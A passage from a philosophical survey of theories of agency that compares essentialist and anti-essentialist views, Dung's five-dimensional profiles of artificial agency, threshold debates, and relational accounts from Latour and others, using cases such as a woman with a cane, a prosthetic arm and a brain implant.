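The conflicts between the three theories also may not be about what an agent is. The man who turns down the drink has a reason to go and a reason to stay away, and a single theory could allow for both. Mosdell accepts that he has not ruled out an overarching structure and says only that we should be sceptical of one. He also begins with a minimal sense of "agent" as anything that can move itself, which covers insects, fish and businesses. His doubts are about a theory of rational agents, and he leaves open whether anything informative could be said about agents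 in the minimal sense.

### What repeated failure shows

Walden asks why exceptions to the existing theories should count against theories nobody has thought of yet. Millgram could answer that every attempt to say what agents have in common has failed, so the next one will probably fail too, which is a pessimistic induction. Walden replies that this reasoning undermines itself. Induction works when the cases are alike enough, but if Millgram is right, agents are too varied for failures with some of them to be much evidence about the rest. Walden thinks games are different, because people invented them and we can be fairly sure they have no hidden nature.

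This reply seems too strong, because the induction can be about philosophers' searches rather than agents. If people keep digging in a field and never find treasure, that is some evidence that there is none, however varied the soil. The evidence is weaker if they could easily have missed the treasure.

Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that agents share a nature. If they don't, every search for a shared nature was bound to fail. If they do, suppose there was still a 70 per cent chance that philosophers would have missed it so far. Philosophers' failure to find one then raises the probability that there is no shared nature from 50 per cent to 1 / (1 + 0.7), or about 59 per cent. If the chance of missing it was only 20 per cent, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent.

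The record of failure should therefore be quite worrying for anyone who expects the nature of agency to be obvious to people who reflect on their own actions. It should worry Barandiaran and colleagues much less, because they think agency consists in a kind of organisation that biologists only began to describe in the 1970s.

### A proof that defeats itself

Millgram's comparison with programming suggests a more ambitious conclusion, that agency could not have a fixed nature. Walden doubts that anyone could prove this without contradiction, because the proof would have to start by saying what agency is like. For example, someone who argues that pets have no biological nature in common, because a pet is just an animal kept for company, has already stated what makes something a pet.

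Walden finds that Kant, Jean-Paul Sartre and Millgram all deny that human agency has the kind of definite nature that a squirrel's has. But they also describe something essential to human agency, which is that nothing settles in advance how a human agent will live. Kant thought that instinct settles how other animals live, while reason lets human beings question their instincts and choose a way of life. Sartre thought that the facts about a knife determine what it is, but that someone could know every fact about herself and still wonder how to live. Millgram thinks that people can replace the standards they live by.

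Walden concludes from this only that a decisive argument against agency having a nature is unlikely, not that agency must have one. Even this may be too pessimistic about such arguments. A premise can be true of agency without telling us what makes something an agent. For example, people keep inventing new forms of action, but they also keep inventing new forms of music and cookery, so this fact doesn't set agency apart. If an anti-essentialist could build a proof on such a premise, the proof would not contain a general theory of agency. And someone who claims only that agents happen to have nothing distinctive in common doesn't need to prove that this is necessarily so.

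Walden thinks there are three stable positions on whether agency has a constitutive nature. The first is that it has a definite nature, such as making plans or aiming at self-understanding. The second is tentative pessimism about whether it has one at all. The third, which Walden holds, is that agency has a special kind of nature that is always open to dispute.

### Agency as a contested kind

His model is art. In 1956, W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested" concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses" (quoted in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*). Gallie thought that people could have perfectly good arguments in these disputes, even though no argument would ever end the disputes.

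Walden explains why art is like this by pointing to two opposing pressures on artists. They have to be original, because stale work is bad art or not art at all, but not so original that no possible audience would recognise the result as art. Each successful innovation changes what people think art can be, and there is no limit to the innovations that might come next.

Serial hyperspecializers are under similar pressures. They usually create a new way of life by modifying an existing one, and they need other people to cooperate. Nobody can be a professor of French without students, colleagues and administrators who treat her as one. Even a hermit depends on others in a weaker sense. A religious hermit differs from someone trying out a simple life in the woods, as Henry David Thoreau did, in practices such as prayer, which a spectator could recognise. So Walden thinks a person who invents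 a way of life is proposing a conception of agency, which others can accept or resist.

If Walden is right, constitutivists can't show that any particular aim is essential to agency, because someone may always try to live without it and win recognition for doing so. But he suspects they could recover part of what they wanted. Agents may have to take part in the dispute about agency, and to do so they must accept that other people have some say in how they live. This idea is an important part of some moral theories, though Walden only sketches it.

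The comparison with art is weakest on the point that matters most for a general theory, which is whether people dispute what belongs in the category. People asked whether the urinal Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917 was art, but nobody asks whether the first comics inker is an agent. If her career fails because no publisher will take her seriously, she is not a comics inker, but she is still an agent. People argue endlessly about how to live, but this doesn't show that they are arguing about what an agent is.

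People who seem to disagree about what agency is may also be using the word for different things. The same problem arises with art. If one person's idea of art centres on Wagner's operas and another's on Greek pottery, they might mean different things by "art". Walden answers that they have a common subject because they also disagree about whether the operas are any good. It is hard to find a similar disagreement when a biologist says that bacteria are agents and a follower of Davidson denies it, since they may agree about everything the bacterium does and not disagree about whether it does it well.

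### Beyond human agents

Most of these arguments are about people. Mosdell's examples depend on a person who can reflect on her desires, plans and family traditions. Squirrels don't change careers, and Walden accepts that zoologists could discover what is distinctive of a squirrel's agency. So on his view, squirrels have a definite sort of agency, while the nature of human agency is permanently in dispute. But he doesn't say why both count as agency, which is what a general theory is supposed to explain.

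The argument about serial hyperspecializers might extend to a machine that could replace its own standards. Zardai, citing Millgram, notes that machines can easily work out the means to an end, but this alone need not count as acting for a purpose if they don't choose their purposes roughly as people do.

Millgram's comparison with programming applies much more widely. Engineers invent control structures for robots, and evolution has produced very different ones in bacteria, wasps and people. It would be surprising if one of these designs turned out to be essential to agency. But this is only an argument against treating any one design as the nature of agency, not against a more abstract theory that covers them all.

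The argument from exceptions also applies to every kind of agent, and gets stronger as the range of cases widens. Davidson's theory excludes cats, Kelley's excludes any bacterium that represents nothing, and Barandiaran and colleagues exclude any deliberator with nothing at stake. Each theorist could reply that the excluded case is not really an agent, but if they all do, healthy adult humans will be almost the only agents everyone agrees on.

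### What each side would have to produce

To answer the anti-essentialists, a defender of a general theory of agency must use its main term in the same sense throughout. If agency is control, for instance, "control" has to mean the same thing for a spider, a company and a person. The defender also needs a reason for excluding apparent agents that doesn't come from the wish to save her theory. The theory should explain why agents differ as much as they do, as an account of computation can explain how very different programs perform the same calculation. She doesn't have to derive norms from the theory or settle every borderline case.

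An anti-essentialist about agency needs several successful local theories that have nothing important in common, not just a longer list of failed general ones. Chemists showed that jade has no single nature by identifying two minerals, each of which accounts for the properties of its own samples. Similarly, one theory of agency might explain a bacterium's swimming by its metabolism, and another might explain a company's contracts by the rules that give its officers authority. The anti-essentialist would then have to show that nothing is lost by keeping these explanations separate, and in particular that "goal" and "control" mean something different in each.

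DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biologists can explain what bacteria do without mentioning agency. This is a first step toward the case against a general theory, but if the argument succeeds, it may show only that bacteria are not agents. A general theory would then not need to cover them.

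## Several concepts of agent, or one concept with several dimensions

A biologist who calls a bacterium an agent and a follower of Davidson who denies it could both be right if they have different concepts of agent, each suited to a different purpose. Or they could share one concept with several dimensions, so that a bacterium has only some of what makes a person an agent. People easily confuse these positions because both allow for very different agents, but the biologist and the philosopher are talking about the same thing only if they share one concept.

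### Okasha's four concepts

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four concepts of agent. One is the minimal agent, which is anything that does something, as opposed to having something done to it. In an example Okasha borrows from Fred Dretske, a rat that moves its paw towards a lever to get food is doing something, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat is not. Dretske thinks the difference is whether the immediate cause of the movement is inside or outside the rat. Hearts are minimal agents because they beat, and many machines are minimal agents too. A species is not, even though biologists say it "goes" extinct, because extinction happens to a species when all its members die.

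An intelligent agent is something that senses its environment and responds to it, which is roughly what Russell and Norvig mean by an agent. Nearly all organisms qualify, and so does the immune system.

In economics, a rational agent chooses as if it were trying to get as much utility as possible. It need not actually be trying, as long as its choices are consistent. For example, an animal that chooses apples over pears and pears over plums must also choose apples over plums. An economist can then assign the fruits the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and say that the animal always takes the available fruit with the highest number. Researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and even insects choose consistently.

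An intentional agent, as Davidson described it, has beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its behaviour. Bacteria are not intentional agents, and researchers disagree about which animals are.

Okasha thinks the right concept depends on why a biologist is talking about agents. Some biologists want to explain what makes organisms different from other living things, such as organs and ecosystems. The minimal concept is too weak for this because it includes hearts. The intentional concept leaves out most organisms. The intelligent concept comes closest, but it also includes the immune system, so Okasha thinks it needs an addition, probably some notion of autonomy.

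Other biologists treat organisms as if they were agents to understand how their behaviour evolved. They might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it. They are using the intentional concept, but they need not believe that the rat has such thoughts. The biologist Alan Grafen instead uses something like the economist's concept, replacing utility with a measure of evolutionary fitness.

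Okasha places the minimal and intentional concepts at opposite ends of a continuum, but his four concepts do not form a series in which each includes the one before. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples has inconsistent preferences, so she is not a rational agent in the economist's sense. She is still an intentional agent, because she acts on her beliefs and desires when she buys fruit. An insect could choose consistently without having any beliefs, and so be a rational agent in that sense without being an intentional one.

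Having several concepts of agent does not rule out a general theory. Every intelligent, rational or intentional agent also does things, so one could say that the minimal concept covers all agents and the others describe special kinds. But an internal cause is not enough for doing something, as the tremors of Parkinson's disease show. Okasha accepts that there is more to say about what counts as internal. Explaining this would require something like the distinction Frankfurt needed between what a person guides and what one of her parts guides.

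### A single scale

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that neither a very broad notion of agency nor a very narrow one can distinguish between AI systems. As he applies Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, all AI systems are agents, while by Davidson's standard none are. He therefore proposes a scale of separate levels with progressively stricter criteria, from the broad notion at the bottom to Davidson's at the top.

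For a middle level, Longin suggests a "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children keep track of what other people believe without fully understanding what a belief is. Suppose a woman puts a ball in a box and leaves, and someone moves the ball to a basket. A child who has kept track of where the woman last saw the ball will expect her to look in the box. Longin thinks a machine that could recognise goals and keep track of objects in this way would have more agency than an ordinary program, even without full-blown beliefs or intentions.

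But this ability does not clearly belong between the other two levels. A solitary animal might act on its beliefs about where food is without keeping track of what other animals want or have seen. It would then meet the criteria for the top level but not the middle one. Longin could choose a different middle level, but the same problem will arise whenever an agent can have either of two abilities without the other. Anyone using a single scale must then ignore one of the abilities or decide how much weight to give each.

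### Dung's five dimensions

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats each ability as a separate dimension of agency. A system's agency profile is its position on all five dimensions.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs it. Dung understands "aims" and "tries" as Dennett does, so a system counts as having goals if it is useful to ascribe them to it. All living things qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking any state.

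A more strongly goal-directed system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. Dung contrasts this with habit, where an animal has learned which actions tend to be rewarded but does not represent what they will bring about. Psychologists can tell the difference by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive. A rat that represents the outcome will press less, while a rat acting out of habit will keep pressing.

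Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intervention. Animals have at least some autonomy because they start moving by themselves, unlike a television, which someone has to switch on. A system has more autonomy if it relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designer or evolution built into it. Cats are highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

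Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A program that only gives a person information to act on has no efficacy. A program that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little, and a robot that achieves its goals in the physical world unaided has a lot.

Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. It requires having learned that one thing can be worth getting for the sake of another. A fixed routine does not count as planning, so the sphex wasp's handling of her caterpillar would not show that she can plan.

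The last dimension is intentionality, by which Dung means acting for reasons. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The beliefs need not be exactly like human ones, but the system must be able to combine them with one another and with different motives, and revise them when it gets new evidence. Dung leaves open whether there is a less demanding way to act for reasons.

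Dung leaves consciousness out of all five dimensions, partly because it is so hard to investigate and including it would turn disagreements about which things are conscious into disagreements about which things are agents. He does not claim that an unconscious being could actually score highly on all five.

### Comparing two profiles

Dung gives an exact condition for saying that one system has more agency than another. If the scores of system A are a₁ to a₅ and those of system B are b₁ to b₅, then A has more agency than B if:

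aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every dimension i, and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one

By this rule, a cat has more agency than a bacterium because it does at least as well on every dimension and better on autonomy and planning.

A bacterium swims without anyone telling it to start, whereas a language model that uses tools does nothing until somebody gives it a prompt, so the bacterium scores higher on autonomy. The model scores higher on planning because it can work through a task in which each step prepares for the next, which the bacterium cannot do. Since each scores higher on one dimension, neither has more agency than the other, whatever their remaining scores are. Dung thinks it does not always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

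This comparison assumes that autonomy is a single scale. The bacterium starts acting by itself but relies mostly on inherited responses, while the model waits for a prompt but acquired most of its abilities through training. Dung counts learning only as an addition to the ability to start acting by oneself, so the model remains at the bottom. But this puts one ability before the other, which separate dimensions were supposed to make unnecessary. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to measure the agency of AI systems, argues that autonomy itself has multiple dimensions. Splitting it would be more accurate, but fewer systems can be ranked as dimensions are added.

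The efficacy dimension has a stranger result. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, although they score highly on every other dimension. A bacterium can move and affect its surroundings unaided. Under Dung's rule, then, a person with locked-in syndrome does not have more agency than a bacterium, which is very hard to believe. Efficacy seems partly to measure what an agent's circumstances allow it to do. Untying a woman from a chair lets her affect more of her surroundings, but it does not make her more of an agent.

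### Whether agency needs a threshold

Dung also holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions and is not an agent. He argues from the example of a robot that selects its movements at random. The robot needs nobody to guide it and might knock over a vase unaided, but its independence serves no purpose.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that looking for a line between agents and non-agents hinders the study of AI in society. They object to "threshold accounts", which give a single set of conditions for being an agent, usually based on adult humans. One example is Kenneth Himma's view that agency requires consciousness. Such accounts typically imply that chatbots are not agents, and Symons and Abumusab think this conclusion discourages people from asking how chatbots affect friendships, markets and politics by talking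 to people.

They also discuss a Tesla that has an accident on autopilot. To decide how much to blame the driver, we need to know which decisions were hers and which were the car's. The car may make good decisions on a motorway and worse ones in a busy city. It may be particularly bad at following local customs, such as how close to the pavement to drive to let an ambulance pass. Anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on the wheels too quickly for the driver to be conscious of it, so she is not to blame for what they do. Saying only that the driver is an agent and the car is not misses these differences.

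This is a good argument for describing machines in detail, but a weaker one against thresholds. An investigator can find out that the braking system released the brakes, just as she can find out that a valve failed, without deciding whether the system is an agent. Symons and Abumusab also rely on a threshold when they use Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions to argue that chatbots are minimal social agents, and to explain why a gliding bird is an agent but a cloud is not. Their argument is therefore mostly against setting the threshold as high as an adult human.

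In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) reply that the traditional threshold is indeed too human, but that there should still be one. They think having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, because people treat agents differently. If a cat likes pushing things off tables, its owners stop leaving mugs there. People rely on machines without trusting them, and keep safeguards in place. They think that if a language model were an agent like us, people could give it responsibilities they normally give only to one another.

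Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count something as an agent only if what it does depends on its individual history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and its actions change these in turn. It must also be able to develop new goals. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may start trying to open other things. Single-celled organisms seem to fall short, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think such organisms' reactions depend on the kind of organism they are rather than on their individual experience. Dung, by contrast, counts a bacterium as an agent.

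Treating agents differently does not show that the agents themselves differ sharply. The law treats people differently from the day they turn 18, although they mature gradually. Trust also requires more than agency. A cat is an agent, but people don't trust it to be careful with breakable things. Trust in a language model would presumably be justified by its understanding of why some things are wrong, along with some concern for people's well-being.

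A better reason to keep a threshold is that a theory of degrees should explain why some things, such as the rock, have no agency at all. Agents above the threshold can still differ greatly, just as some people have no income and the incomes of the rest vary enormously. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) combines the two ideas. It requires every agent to have five elements at least partially, a minimum it describes as "a floor, not a score", and then measures how completely the agent has them.

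People who accept a minimum standard for agency can still disagree about how high it should be. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* also combines minimum requirements with five dimensions, but one requirement is that an AI system pursue its goals by planning in several steps. A program that pursued a goal without planning could be an agent on Dung's account but not on this one.

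### A general theory after all

Dung's threshold commits him to a general theory of agency. He holds that something is an agent unless it scores zero on every dimension, and that nothing can score above zero on any of the other four dimensions without being minimally goal-directed. It follows that something is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed. Dung means this condition to apply to organisms, machines and groups. The core of his theory is close to Dennett's.

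The other dimensions describe how agents differ in pursuing their goals: whether they start by themselves, need help, look far ahead or act for reasons of their own. They don't determine whether something is an agent. This makes the theory more unified than a list of unrelated features would be.

The theory depends heavily on what counts as minimal goal-directedness, which is not entirely clear. A thermostat, for example, seems to pass one part of Dung's test and fail the other. It maintains a temperature despite disturbances, but saying that it wants the room to be warm hardly helps anyone who already knows the rule it follows.

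It is also unclear whether "goal" means the same thing at every level. A bacterium has a goal because its behaviour fits a certain pattern, whereas a more sophisticated animal represents the outcome it is trying to bring about. Dung could say that representing outcomes is a more flexible way to produce the same sort of pattern, since a rat that represents its food can stop pressing the lever when the food is no longer worth having. This is plausible for the rat, but less so for intentionality. A person who reflects on her goals may give one up, which is not a better way of pursuing it. Defenders of the transformative view would say that having a goal is a different thing for a being that can give up its goals on reflection.

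### What Dung leaves undecided

Dung supports his account by arguing that it meets six criteria. A good account should allow agents to have different origins, such as evolution or design, and to be made of different materials. The concept of agency should have explanatory value of its own and not be another name for intelligence or sentience. The account should also fit established usage, make it clear in most cases whether something is an agent, and be informative about how agents differ.

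Dung distinguishes two readings of this argument and remains neutral between them. On a metaphysical reading, the account is meant to capture the nature of agency, and its usefulness is evidence that it is true. On a pragmatic reading, the account is meant only to be useful for comparing systems and thinking about ethical questions, and there need not be any independent facts for it to get right.

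The strength of Dung's criteria depends on whether he wants a tool for comparing machines or an account of what agency is. Fulda holds that a guided missile is not an agent because its goals come from its designers, which conflicts with Dung's criterion that agents can have different origins. If Dung wants to compare machines, he has a good reason to reject Fulda's view, since it would leave no agency in machines to compare. But if he wants to find out what agency is, the criterion assumes something that Fulda disputes. Dung allows that agency might turn out to depend on a particular origin, but says that this would be an empirical discovery. It is hard to see what the discovery would be, because he and Fulda could agree about everything the missile does and how it was made, and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

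Dung's neutrality also leaves open whether all agents share a nature. On the pragmatic reading, someone who thinks agents have no more in common than games do could still find his profiles useful. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* is more openly pragmatic. It measures "agenticness" and avoids the word "agency" so as not to challenge the philosophical concept. According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), people who think agency is a matter of degree often use "agenticness" in this way.

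### Who chooses the dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also draw up profiles, but with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They chose these by looking for common features in seven definitions from computer science, and they wanted a framework that would help people govern AI. Like Dung, they hold that something without a goal is not an agent. But their profiles have no dimension for acting for reasons, and Dung's have none for generality.

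Their purpose affects how they measure efficacy. The score, from 0 to 5, depends on how much a system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is for people. A system with limited influence scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world. If a hospital tests a program on simulated patients and then uses it to treat real ones, the program's efficacy can rise even though the program itself hasn't changed. This is sensible for a regulator, because mistakes with real patients are much worse, but it would be odd to conclude that the program had become more of an agent.

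Dung defends his choice partly by pointing out that earlier researchers have connected each of his dimensions with agency. But earlier researchers disagree about which features matter. A well-known list by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders consists of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. It omits goal-directedness, the one feature that Dung considers necessary, so *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adds a condition about goals and norms from Barandiaran and colleagues. Counting how often a feature appears in such lists shows what people associate with the word "agent", but not whether those associations are correct.

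A more principled list would include every important way agents can differ in pursuing their goals. This criterion would explain why planning is on Dung's list and weight is not. But it would also add generality, and probably speed, persistence and the ability to cooperate. Dung wants to avoid making agency endlessly complicated, which is a reason to keep the list short but doesn't explain why it should contain these five dimensions. Walden, who thinks agency is always open to dispute, would presumably expect people to keep proposing new dimensions.

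On the pragmatic reading, it does not matter much if the list of dimensions is incomplete. A regulator can add generality, and someone studying animals can leave out minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, which Dung says all living things have. On the metaphysical reading, an incomplete list is not necessarily a problem either, since zoologists can say what a mammal is without listing every way mammals differ. But then the threshold defines what an agent is, so Dung's theory can be no better than his account of minimal goal-directedness.

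## Cyborgs and the view that agency lies in relations

Dung's five dimensions all describe what a system can do, and most other theories of agency also look for something in the agent itself, such as beliefs or a metabolism. Some sociologists and philosophers of technology think this is a mistake, and that a thing is an agent because of its relations to other things or people. Similarly, a woman can become an aunt when her sister gives birth, without any change in her own body.

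### Latour's actants

The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop actor-network theory, which describes societies as networks of connected people and things. In *On actor-network theory*, Latour (1997) defines an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". An actant need not be human or have motives. Latour took the word from the study of stories. There, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, it means a role that a human character may or may not fill. For example, a cursed ring that drives the plot can be an actant.

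Latour counts something as an actant if it makes a difference to what some other agent does. A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it, as they do for a sign outside a school. Actants need not force anyone to do anything. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* compares the uses that designers build into artefacts to film scripts, which guide a performance without fully determining it. In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) says that tools always modify the goals their users had in mind. For example, a man who wants revenge may set out to kill once he has a gun. Course material from FutureLearn explains that the man and the gun then form a new actant, and that neither has an "essence" apart from such relations.

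Latour's best argument is that we cannot explain how human societies last if we count only people. Baboons have to keep renewing their alliances by grooming one another and staying close, whereas people can rely on walls, fences and written records, which work even while everyone is asleep. A barbed-wire fence keeps sheep in a field more reliably than a shepherd and her dog, so it would be odd for an account of how the sheep stay there to include the dog but not the fence.

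This is a good reason to include the fence in the explanation, but a weaker reason to call it an agent, because an explanation can include things that don't act. The depth of a river may explain why an army stayed on one bank, even if the river did nothing to the army.

### Agency as impact

A proposal from 2024, which came out of debates about how to govern technology, identifies agency with impact. On this view, something is an agent if people experience its effects and it influences what they do. Suppose one doctor ignores an ultrasound image and relies on her own judgement, while another bases his diagnosis on the same image. The ultrasound machine is an agent only in the second case, although it worked the same way in both. The view also applies to people. A technician has more agency at a company that adopts her ideas about safety than at one that ignores them.

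The best reason for the view comes from rules that require a person to supervise an automated system. These rules usually assume that people improve the system's decisions because they can reason and make moral judgements. But a supervisor can also get tired, trust the machine too readily, or lose skills she no longer practises. We therefore cannot infer what she contributes from what she is capable of. If she approves every recommendation without thinking, the system may have more effect on the outcome than she does.

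Anyone designing such rules should look at what supervisors actually do. But this doesn't show that a supervisor with no influence lacks agency. The technician whose company ignores him still speaks up, writes reports and decides whether to resign. He seems better described as an agent with little influence.

### Being answerable to others

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle say they think Latour's view neglects power and accountability. They argue that agency depends on being accountable to other people, and that it makes no sense to call agency a property of an individual or to measure how much of it a machine has.

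Timaite and Castelle take their framework from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame a person and ask for her reasons, and that she can have a right or a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, namely an obligation to return favours.

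Timaite and Castelle support their view with research on how people distinguish agents from other things. The grammar of some languages, such as Samoan, can give clues about whom a speaker regards as the agent. People who share a language and culture can still disagree about what counts as an agent, as users of chatbots do. The view also explains why it matters whether something was an action. If a guest knocks over a glass of wine, her host may expect an apology, but not if a draught blows it over. To test whether people really regard AI systems as agents, Timaite and Castelle ask whether anyone would give one a gift and expect it to reciprocate.

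They draw on *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which describes agency as a social status, a licence that others grant. If only agents can grant the licence, and nobody is an agent without it, it is hard to see how anyone could have been the first agent. The best answer is probably that people license one another, much as the speakers of a language jointly give its words their meanings.

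A more serious difficulty is that a community can be wrong about who is an agent. Suppose a society treats some of its members as property and never asks them for their reasons. These people still plan, work and perhaps escape. Anicker and colleagues could say that the society unjustly withholds a status from them, but the obvious explanation of the injustice is that they can already act for reasons and their society refuses to recognise it.

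### One woman and three devices

A cyborg is an organism with technical parts integrated into its body or the control of its behaviour. Cyborgs are a hard case for every view of agency because they make it unclear what belongs to a system and which things are related to each other. The first problem matters if agency is a property of a system, and the second if it is a relation.

Suppose Ruth goes blind and learns to walk with a white cane. She sweeps it in front of her and finds a kerb. On most theories, Ruth is the only agent here, and she moved the cane. It is less obvious where she ends, because with practice she may seem to feel the kerb at the tip of the cane and not in her palm. But a driver can feel the road through the tyres, and this doesn't make the car part of the driver. Ruth can also put the cane down without losing part of herself.

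For Latour, the cane is an actant because Ruth walks differently with it. If agency is impact, there seem to be three agents: the cane, which alerts Ruth to the kerb; Ruth, who decides where to go; and the two together, which cause other pedestrians to step aside. Some relational theorists instead say that only whole combinations of people and things have agency, but it is hard to know where a combination ends. A radar and its operator belong to a military unit, the unit belongs to an army, and the army may belong to an alliance. If only the largest combination is an agent, the operator is not one. Allowing agents at every level avoids this result, but there could be a great many of them. A radar, an operator, a commander and a missile make 15 possible combinations, counting each of the four alone, and any with an impact of its own would be an agent.

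Timaite and Castelle's view gives a simpler answer. If the cane hits someone's ankle, Ruth apologises, and nobody expects an explanation from the cane.

Ruth later loses an arm and gets a prosthetic one that adapts to her. Sensors detect activity in the muscles above it, and software learns which patterns she produces when she wants to close the hand. Ruth also learns to produce patterns that the software recognises easily. When a paper cup she is holding starts to slip, the hand tightens its grip automatically.

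It still seems right to say that Ruth picked up the cup. She relies on the arm much as Kelley's patient relies on the doctor with the hammer, and so controls the movement in Kelley's sense. Noller (2024) similarly describes AI as extended human agency. But if the software misreads a twitch and the hand crushes the cup, Ruth did not crush it. The movement is like a muscle spasm, except that it comes from software that is trying, in Dennett's sense, to do what she wants.

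It is harder to say how many agents there are. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the arm might be an agent, since it would have learned a different rule if closing the hand had affected Ruth differently. However, their procedure would merge the arm and Ruth into one agent, as it does with a person and a robot helper. Merging them is less clearly an error in Ruth's case, because the helper is her own arm.

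The boundary matters in practice because, if a stranger deliberately breaks the arm, Ruth may feel that he has injured her, while her insurer may treat the arm as damaged property. Latour says that a network has no inside or outside, only connections, so he would not look for a boundary. His position is consistent, but it doesn't help Ruth and the insurer settle their disagreement.

Finally, Ruth develops Parkinson's disease, and surgeons implant electrodes in her brain. The device records her brain activity and adjusts its stimulation as her symptoms change. Her hand stops shaking and she writes a letter. She is the only author, because the device plays no part in choosing what she writes. But unlike the arm, which carries out decisions Ruth has already made, the implant affects the organ she makes them with, and it does so without her noticing.

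Suppose the stimulation also makes her impulsive, and she spends her savings on a grand piano. She wanted the piano and knew what she was doing, so the standard theory counts the purchase as her action, even if she would not have wanted it had she not had the device. Bratman might ask whether the purchase fits her policies about money. It may not, but people without implants also buy things that go against their policies, and those purchases still count as theirs.

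If agency depends on accountability, it matters whether the shop and Ruth's family hold her to the purchase. They might do so at first, then change their minds when a doctor explains what the device was doing. But that would be because they had learned something about how she came to buy the piano. Their view of whether she is accountable seems to depend on a judgement about her agency, so it is hard to see how her agency could consist in that view.

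### The organism's reply

Theorists of biological autonomy object to treating a person and her tools as equal partners. Ruth's body maintains itself, so things can go well or badly for her, but the cane, the arm and the implant do nothing to keep themselves in existence. On this view, they are interfaces that change how Ruth deals with the world but are not agents themselves. The same goes for most current technology, including robots with some living parts, unless the whole robot maintains itself. The view also implies that engineers should extend the agency people already have instead of trying to build a second agent to help them.

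This reply restores the difference between user and tool. It explains the case of the cane well, because Ruth and the cane affect each other but only Ruth has anything to lose. It also explains why being inside Ruth's skull is not enough to make the implant part of her.

The reply is less decisive about the implant than it first appears. By Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the implant is part of Ruth if it belongs to the network of interdependent processes that makes her an agent. Its adjustments depend on her brain activity and enable movements she needs to feed herself. Its battery seems to exclude it, because a process in the network would run down without the others, and the implant would go on working without her. If engineers powered the implant with sugar from her blood, it would stop when she died, and by this definition it might well be part of her. Moreno and Mossio would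 probably still exclude it, because her body cannot make a new one. The organism's boundary is therefore not simply the skin, and two versions of the same theory can imply different boundaries.

### A person and a tool as one agent

Tomczyk uses Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions to argue that a person and a cognitive artefact, such as a smartphone or a computer program, can together be an autonomous agent. She starts from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that thinking can extend beyond the body. When a woman works out a problem on a computer, she changes what is on the screen, which changes what she thinks of next. When a person and an artefact continuously affect each other in this way, Tomczyk regards them as a single system.

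Tomczyk then argues that this system meets all three conditions. It sets its own boundary, because the person forms the system by taking up the artefact. It is the source of its own activity, and it pursues something of value to itself that the person could not have achieved alone. She admits that the system meets these conditions because of the human being, who is also the source of the intention and the responsibility. But she thinks it doesn't matter which part of the system these come from, because the processes that achieve the goal are spread across the whole of it.

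This last step is doubtful. A system doesn't automatically have every property of its parts, so it isn't clear why a computer and its user should jointly have a goal because the user has one. The argument is stronger for what the system achieves than for what it values. If neither the woman nor the computer could have solved the problem alone, it is natural to say they solved it together, though she may still be the only one who needed it solved.

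Tomczyk also accepts that the boundary depends partly on the observer. She follows Fred Cummins, who returns to Barandiaran and colleagues' example of the kitten and its mother. An observer could treat the whole feline family as one system, and then the movement comes from inside it. Similarly, someone using a computer will usually think of herself as separate from it, while a researcher studying how people solve problems may count them as one system. This makes the theory more flexible but creates a serious problem, because Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to draw its own boundary so that the boundary would not depend on an observer.

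### Whether relational views are general theories

Relational views of agency can be essentialist, because what all agents share could be a relation. They can sound anti-essentialist because they deny that agents share an inner nature. Coins, banknotes and cowrie shells have little in common physically, but they have all been money because people accepted them in exchange for goods. This explains what makes something money everywhere, even though people in different places accept different things.

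Timaite and Castelle's view has this form. They hold that being accountable is essential to agency in every society, although societies differ in whom they hold accountable and for what. Their theory of agency is therefore general, and it excludes bacteria, because people don't ask bacteria to give reasons for what they do. The account of agency as impact also gives one condition for every agent, but its defenders offer it as a useful concept for governing technology and do not claim to have discovered what agency really is. Like Dung's profiles on the pragmatic reading, it could be useful even if agency had no nature.

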